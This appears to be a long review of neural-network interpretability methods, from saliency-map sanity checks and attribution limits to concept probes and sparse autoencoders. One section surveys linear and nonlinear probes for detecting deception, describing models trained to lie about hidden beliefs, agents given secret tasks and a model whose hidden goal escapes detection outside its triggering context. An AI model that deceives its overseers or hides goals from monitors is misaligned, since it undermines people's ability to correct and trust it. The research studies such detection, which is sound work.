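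Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue, which they call implementation invariance, because scores meant to assign credit for an output shouldn't depend on how the network computes it. But anyone looking for learned concepts needs to know how the network computes the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) names DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score back through the layers, as methods that lack this property. These methods also score each input without explaining what the layers represent. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method addresses neither the interactions between inputs nor the logic of the network.

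### Do the maps depend on the network?

A map may be wrong even as a description of the function. A simple edge detector can outline a bird without using the network, so a map that outlines a bird can look convincing without describing the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether maps change when the network does. They replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks.

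Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to score regions of the image. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because it produced nearly the same map when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched the original. The bird remained visible partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which carries the input's shape into the map.

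In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the images may have caused some of these failures. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in a picture, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and its map will then resemble the trained network's even if the method works. They built tasks in which they knew which part of the image determined the label. One example paired a photograph of an espresso with one of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

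The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to show that a method can fail the original test and still be useful. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the corrected test may be too easy to help researchers choose between methods. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a classifier that produces its own maps, finds that the maps change when the weights do, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That inference goes too far, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

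### Removing the inputs that supposedly matter

Another way to check a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether accuracy falls. As with deleted words, though, accuracy may fall only because the network never saw such gaps in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the fall happened because the first classifier had not been trained on such images, rather than because information was lost.

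Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks after every removal. For each method, the researchers ranked the pixels of every image in three datasets, removed the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trained five networks on each modified dataset. Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels. For plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, it reduced accuracy less than random removal in every dataset and at every level of removal, and these methods did no better than an edge detector.

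SmoothGrad, which averages the scores for several noisy copies of an image, was no better than random. Squaring the scores before averaging them worked far better, as did taking their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

These results are harder to interpret than they look, because ROAR tests a newly trained network rather than the one the maps describe. Suppose the original network recognises a bird by its beak, and a map correctly highlights the beak. A new network trained on pictures without beaks can learn to use the feathers instead, with little loss of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and test several levels of removal partly to detect it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, for example when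 they form the shape of a bird.

ROAR may also favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on small photographs. When Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or a version of SHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. GradCAM did much better, but its maps are smooth, and the study's own method caught up with it after the researchers smoothed that method's maps too. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. The poor result for Integrated Gradients has held up in more than one study, but a high ROAR score may partly reflect blurriness.

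### When methods disagree

If there were one correct set of scores, good methods should agree on it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, plain gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input. The data were re-arrest records, credit applications, news articles and photographs.

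"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest for a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten held the same rank in both lists. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had come across such disagreements in their work.

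Some disagreements between methods are legitimate. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input and so determines the output. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Both answers are correct by their own definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. But a user who sees only two conflicting lists of important inputs can't tell whether the disagreement is legitimate.

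*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This might make a model simpler to explain, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can make the same mistake.

A dishonest developer can also manipulate the explanations some methods produce. LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble real cases. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues (2020) showing that both methods are vulnerable to deliberate attacks. For instance, a lender could build a model that detects altered applications and scores them by income, while scoring real applicants by race. The explanation would then wrongly identify income as what mattered. This is little threat to developers examining their own models, but it is a risk for outside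 auditors, who may only be able to query a model.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

Some errors don't require a dishonest model or a faulty calculation. People often take a positive score to mean that raising the input would raise the output. Three simple functions show why this is unsafe. Each has one input, so completeness alone fixes its score at f(1) − f(0) for the input 1 and the baseline 0:

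| Function | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The score is the same whether a small increase in x would raise the output, leave it almost unchanged or lower it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Its main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

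The theorem makes two further assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, and the set of possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple bent lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. The user then tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the score alone. Whatever rule they use, in the worst case

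rate of correct detections ≤ rate of false alarms

which is no better than ignoring the score and tossing a coin. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but compensate for the difference elsewhere, so that they get the same score.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded what happened to the output. They then checked how well the scores predicted whether to raise or lower the input, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test is harsh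 because it treats each pixel as a separate input, and people rarely want to know the effect of changing one pixel.

Attribution can still be defended for narrower uses. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most methods are correct, or to using the gradient to describe the effect of very small changes. It also doesn't show that complete methods are wrong about how to divide the difference between the output and the baseline output among the inputs. The mistake is to use that division to answer a different question. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) had already made a similar distinction, listing "How could the output be changed?" among the questions that explanations of this type cannot answer.

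Choosing the baseline deliberately helps less here than it did with XOR. Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients usually did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each input's minimum value, but both were often near chance, and users could not know in advance which was better. They propose defining the question precisely and running the model many times instead. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method works better for data with few inputs, such as a short loan application, than for photographs.

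### Patterns instead of pixels, and language models

A score for a single pixel is also hard to understand, even if it is correct. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, score larger patterns instead. Their method, DictXAI, rewrites an input x as a sum of a few patterns d₁ to d_K from a dictionary that they fix in advance:

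x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_K d_K + d₀

The patterns might be edges at particular positions and angles. The remainder d₀ makes the sum exactly equal to x, so the network's output doesn't change. An ordinary attribution method then scores the amounts α instead of the pixels. Schnake and colleagues report that this can trace a model's errors to recognisable flaws in the data, and also apply it to heart recordings and chemical measurements.

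The patterns come from the researchers or the data, not from the network, so a high score for an edge means that the output depends on the edge, not that the network represents edges. The choice of dictionary also matters. For handwritten digits, a dictionary of 800 patterns learned from examples left about half as much reconstruction error as one of about 10,000 patterns defined by a formula. DictXAI also inherits the limits of the existing attribution methods it relies on.

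The numbers in this debate come mostly from image classifiers, tables of data and small text classifiers, so they don't show how accurate attribution is for large language models. Some of the difficulties clearly apply to those models too. An exact Shapley calculation for a 20-token prompt involves about a million subsets of tokens, and each extra token doubles that number. Sundararajan and colleagues' baseline for text is a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual input. A model that writes a paragraph also needs a new set of scores for each token it produces, and a list of influential words in the prompt doesn't show how the model got from those words to the next token.

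Attribution can still uncover dependencies that nobody thought to look for. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, they found that it treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A developer can test such a finding by changing the name and running the network again. The test is valid even if the attribution method is wrong, so the method only has to suggest something worth testing.

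## How well can a human concept be located inside a network?

A heat map can show that a classifier used the striped part of a zebra photograph, but not whether it used the stripes, the colours or the outline. To find out, a researcher can collect examples of stripes, look for a pattern of activations they share, and check whether that pattern affects the output.

### Training a linear probe

The simplest probes are linear, and they leave the network itself unchanged. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, runs them through the network and records the activation vector a for each. The probe then computes

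z = w · a + b, probability that the concept is present = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts only w and b, until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The vector w is then a direction for the concept. Finally, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on examples held out of training.

High accuracy on those examples shows that the concept can be predicted from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Suppose that Network A from the XOR example has an extra neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), with an output weight of 0:

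y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0 × h₃

A probe for "the first input is on" can rely on h₃ and be right every time, although h₃ has no effect on the output.

### From a direction to a TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method that connects a concept's direction to the output. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations for, say, striped pictures from those for random pictures. The concept vector v has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. For each image of a class, TCAV computes how the class score S would change after a tiny step along v:

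sensitivity = ∇S · v

Here ∇S is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. For example, take a layer of two neurons, the concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8) and five photographs of zebras:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
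| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
| 5 | (3, −2) | 0.2 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. Only the signs count, so photograph 2 contributes as much as photograph 1. In the modified Network A, the concept vector is (0, 0, 1) and the gradient of the output is (1, −2, 0). TCAV therefore correctly gives a sensitivity of 0, whereas the probe alone would be misleading.

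Any set of pictures produces a vector, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" seemed to be an important concept for zebras, but this test eliminated it.

The TCAV paper also tested the method in a case where the researchers had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures with captions written into them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated whether it relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps which one a network relied on, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

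A concept vector captures whatever distinguishes the examples, which may not be what the person who chose them had in mind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, so a high score for "CEO" could reflect suits. TCAV has the same saturation problem as plain gradients.

### Did the probe do the work?

A flexible probe may learn to predict a concept that the network never organised its activations around. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes had to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and reused it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The difference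 between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have achieved its accuracy mostly through memorisation. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4), which suggests that the first layer was more accurate because it made individual words easier to recognise.

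*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, which isn't the case in any real language task. Selectivity therefore measures how well a probe can memorise words, and different controls are needed to detect other shortcuts.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea for probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random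 positive example above a random negative one, exceeded the control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A selective probe can still detect something the network doesn't use. The extra neuron in Network A would pass any control of this kind.

### Erasing the concept

A more direct test is to remove the concept and see whether behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to the activations from which BERT predicts words. If a probe's direction w has length 1, they can remove it with

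a′ = a − (w · a)w

The dot product w · a′ is then 0 for every input, so that probe no longer works. Another probe might still find the concept along a different direction, so the researchers repeated the step until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal, because its input included the word it had to predict.

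| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

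BERT clearly depends on parts of speech at this stage. It doesn't depend on where phrases start, although a probe can detect this 85% of the time. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used this information in earlier layers. Across the six properties in their study, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from erasing a property.

The result for grammatical relations is weaker, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions badly damages the model whichever directions are removed. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell to 4.7% after either kind of removal.

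Imprecise erasure can also make a useful concept look unused. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original erasure method with two newer ones on three properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more harm than erasing the property in two of the three cases. Researchers would normally take that result as no evidence that the network uses the property. This never happened with the newer methods. All three methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, so a later nonlinear layer might still use what remains.

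### Rewriting a classifier in named concepts

A post hoc concept bottleneck model expresses a classifier in terms of named concepts. It keeps the trained network fixed up to some layer, converts that layer's activations into scores for concepts such as "striped" and "red", and trains a new final classifier to predict the class from those scores. Such a model can be nearly as accurate as a linear classifier that uses the raw activations. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports average accuracies across 11 image tasks of 86.97% for the concept model and 87.38% for the linear classifier.

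Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show why such accuracy says little about the concepts. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that somebody defines the scores arbitrarily:

"striped" = a₁ + a₂, "red" = a₁ − a₂

The final classifier can recover a₁ as half the sum of the scores and a₂ as half their difference, and then classify exactly as the original network did, whatever the scores are called. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random scores, provided that the original final layer is linear and the activations vary in no more dimensions than there are scores. On a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, classification was nearly as accurate with random scores as with the same number of supposedly meaningful ones.

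They identify two ways in which the concept scores go wrong. The examples used to learn a concept may look different from the images in the task, as when "striped" comes from abstract patterns and the task involves objects. Alternatively, the labels may come from another AI model that makes systematic mistakes, such as reporting a boat whenever there is water. Random mistakes do much less harm because they tend to cancel out. Wrong labels leave the learned concept intact if, averaged over the images,

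(supplied label − true label) × activation = 0

for every neuron. If the labelling model reports boats wherever it sees water, its errors go together with the activations for water, and the average isn't zero.

To measure the harm, the researchers used artificial images of objects such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept. They compared the trained final classifier with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes:

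| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on task images | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels on abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, a model that matches images with text | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

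The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case because it learned to compensate for bad concept scores. The correct rule can't compensate, so bad scores show up in its results. Guessing the class would be right about 3% of the time. Grounding DINO's 85% is probably misleading too, because if most concepts are absent from most images, a detector that rarely reports a concept will usually be right.

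CLIP and Grounding DINO learned from natural images, so they may do better on photographs than on geometric shapes. But a developer could not tell this from task accuracy alone. When the concept examples come from another dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish them from the task images. The more easily the classifier did this, the less accurate the concepts were on the task, with a correlation above 0.9.

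### What completeness guarantees

A set of concepts is complete if it retains enough information to reproduce the network's output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give mathematical bounds on how far a set falls short. Their bounds apply when an encoder turns activations into concept scores and a decoder turns the scores back into activations. They define three errors:

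- *Reconstruction error* is the typical distance between the original activations and the decoded ones.
- *Fidelity error* is the typical change in the output when the decoded activations replace the originals.
- *Completeness error* is the smallest output error that any final classifier could achieve using the scores alone.

The decoder followed by the rest of the network is one possible final classifier, so the best one can't do worse. Therefore

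completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the most that the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activations. If the output is 3a₁ + 4a₂, for instance, L is 5, and a reconstruction error of 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5. An error along the direction (4, −3) would not change it at all, so the bound can be pessimistic. In ResNet-50, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound at one layer and a tenth at another.

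The framework also covers scores for how much each concept contributed to an output. If the decoder and the rest of the network are both linear, these scores add up to the output computed from the decoded activations, which differs from the original output only by the fidelity error. With a nonlinear decoder, the guaranteed upper bound on the error was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error.

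A set of concepts can be complete even if the concepts have the wrong names. The arbitrary "striped" and "red" scores above are complete because they allow perfect reconstruction. Kůr and colleagues accept that the meaning of the concepts needs to be evaluated separately.

### Looking for deception in language models

Researchers often use probes to look for deception in current language models. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves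 considered their probe insufficient as a robust defence.

Probes often perform worse on new kinds of data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on examples like those in training. All but one scored above 0.95 on one new dataset, but the best score on a role-play dataset was only 0.706. An earlier probe had scored 0.964 on that role-play dataset in a much larger model, so model size may explain part of the difference.

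Success on a new topic can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the lies in all three subjects shared a template that the probe may have learned instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more basic ambiguity. If the training examples show only models that follow instructions to answer truthfully, "true" and "what the instructions prescribe" have identical labels, and no training procedure can determine which one a probe has learned. In one comparison, two probes were perfect on held-out examples of this kind but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same deceptive trials.

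Researchers also need to know what a model believes before they can call a statement a lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One such model used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, then denied knowing the user's gender. For Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested to 0.52 on these trained-in lies. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some of the loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the data. A new probe, which used the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

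Another language model that read only the reasoning and the answer scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. The comparison favours this method because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS* by training probes on 163,016 varied transcripts. They tested the probes on AI agents that had a normal task and instructions to carry out a hidden one. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In one set of tests, the best probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The advantage was larger when only 1% of innocent steps could be flagged.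 For one agent, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a language model did. Probes were also far cheaper to run. However, some leading commercial models did badly because their providers blocked many requests.

The strongest probes in that study were nonlinear, and one was a small transformer. For monitoring, it doesn't matter whether the probe or the network does the computation, as long as the probe performs well on new data. But the more computation a probe can do, the less its success shows about how the network represents deception.

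Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. This holds for an ideal reader, but real readers miss things in the transcript. Hidden goals are a good test because the same denial can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and their probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five. But asking each model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", worked equally well. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the transformer probe.

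One of the eight models promoted a fictional company only to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to other users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to other users. If so, a probe can miss a dangerous goal in contexts that don't activate it.

### Only the concepts that someone supplied

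Like Network Dissection, all these methods can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Automating the list saves labour but doesn't remove this limit. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, have a language model propose 25 concepts for each class, such as "whiskers" and "pointy ears" for cats. They then remove the corresponding patterns from a classifier's activations to check that its predictions depend on them. If the classifier relies on something not on the list, the method may attribute that feature's effect to a listed concept that tends to occur with it.

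A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the network may use a slightly different concept from the one supplied, as the Othello model did with "my stone" and "your stone". Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, so they don't claim that the probes can detect a model that misleads people with true statements. Nobody could have collected labelled examples in advance for some of the chess concepts that AlphaZero learned, because no person had those concepts.

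## How well can learned concepts be discovered without naming them first?

Unlike probing, which starts with a named concept, using a sparse autoencoder starts with a network's unlabelled activations. A researcher trains the autoencoder to find recurring directions among them, then tries to work out what each direction stands for. This method could uncover concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the lack of labels also makes it harder to tell whether the result is right.

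### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a layer's activation vector a as a sum of a few features from its dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc) (encoder)

â = W_dec z + b_dec (decoder)

loss = |a − â|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The encoder computes a strength for each of m features. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty on the strengths that pushes most of them to zero. Because only a few features are active at once, there can be many more features than neurons, as the superposition hypothesis requires. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

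Suppose that a layer of three neurons produces a = (2.6, 0.9, 0.1). The dictionary contains the direction (1, 0, 0), which is active on text about dogs, and (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is active on questions. Ignoring the constants, the autoencoder might write

(2.6, 0.9, 0.1) = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0.1, 0.1)

The input is then "dogs" at strength 2 and "question" at strength 1, plus an error that the description leaves out. A third feature pointing along the error could remove it, at a strength of about 0.14. With λ = 0.2, this would reduce the squared error by 0.02 but raise the penalty by 0.028, so training doesn't favor adding the feature. The autoencoder can drop information this way whether or not the network uses that information.

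Researchers add labels such as "dogs" and "question" only after finding the features. They usually show a language model some texts on which a feature is strongly active and others on which it isn't, and ask what distinguishes them. They then test whether the answer predicts the feature's activity on new texts.

A transcoder has the same three parts, but it reproduces a layer's output from that layer's input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. This makes them useful for tracing how one concept leads to another. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for using transcoders instead, but most tests so far concern sparse autoencoders.

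### From one layer to GPT-4

The method became popular through work at Anthropic in 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on activations from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion data points. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this and similar early work found features with short descriptions, such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

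In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied a TopK version to GPT-4. One feature in Claude represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic manipulated it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer. This showed that people can interpret at least some features in a large model and use them to change its behaviour. It did not show what share of the model's concepts a dictionary captures, or whether other methods could do the same job more easily.

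### What the reconstruction leaves out

To see whether the error matters, researchers put the reconstruction into the network in place of the original activations and measure how well the network still predicts the next token. SAEBench, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, reports this as

loss recovered = (L_reconstruction − L_zero) ÷ (L_original − L_zero)

where each L is the network's average prediction error, and L_zero is the error after setting the layer's activations to zero. If the three values are 2.4 for the reconstruction, 10 for zero and 2.0 for the original, the score is 0.95. That sounds nearly perfect, but the network's error has risen by 20%. The score flatters because wiping out a whole layer does so much damage that almost anything looks good beside it. With the same values, the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues accepted when they removed weak neurons would score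 0.993.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the features are the ones the network uses. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could contain a separate entry for every activation vector, and so reconstruct each one with a single active feature without explaining anything. A more common problem, described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that no method of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions.

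Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the gap between reconstruction and recovery on artificial activations with known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and added up about 20 of them for each example. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real models, all four captured about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a variant that limits the number of active features across a batch instead of in each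 example, recovered three of the 3,200.

The test is severe because 3,200 directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than they would in a real model with thousands of dimensions. But the test's features occurred independently of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations in real data to make recovery harder. Either way, the result means a good reconstruction can't be used as evidence that a dictionary is correct.

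### General features with gaps

The sparsity rule causes a problem for hierarchical concepts. Suppose a network represents "starts with a" and "starts with ab" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "about" activates both. With two separate features, each would have strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them could produce the same vector at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Under TopK, the combined feature would take up one of the K places instead of two. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the general "a" feature does not activate on "about" even though the word starts with that letter. Researchers call this absorption. In a related phenomenon called splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows.

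Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, observed this in dictionaries for gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector. The table gives the share of texts with each opening on which a feature was active:

| Dictionary size | Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Starts with "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
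| 2,048 | Starts with "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | Starts with "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | Starts with "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | Starts with "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In the larger dictionary, the general feature misses most of the cases that the specific features cover. The specific directions also contain part of the general one. The "ab" direction, for example, is roughly 0.85 × "ab" + 0.36 × "a" in terms of features from a much larger dictionary.

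Anyone who used the 2,048-feature dictionary to study the network's hierarchy would conclude that the network's concept of "a" has strange exceptions, but the dictionary causes those exceptions. Such gaps can be hard to notice. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that might detect 95% of words starting with "s" and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who checked a few examples would probably label it "starts with s" and trust it.

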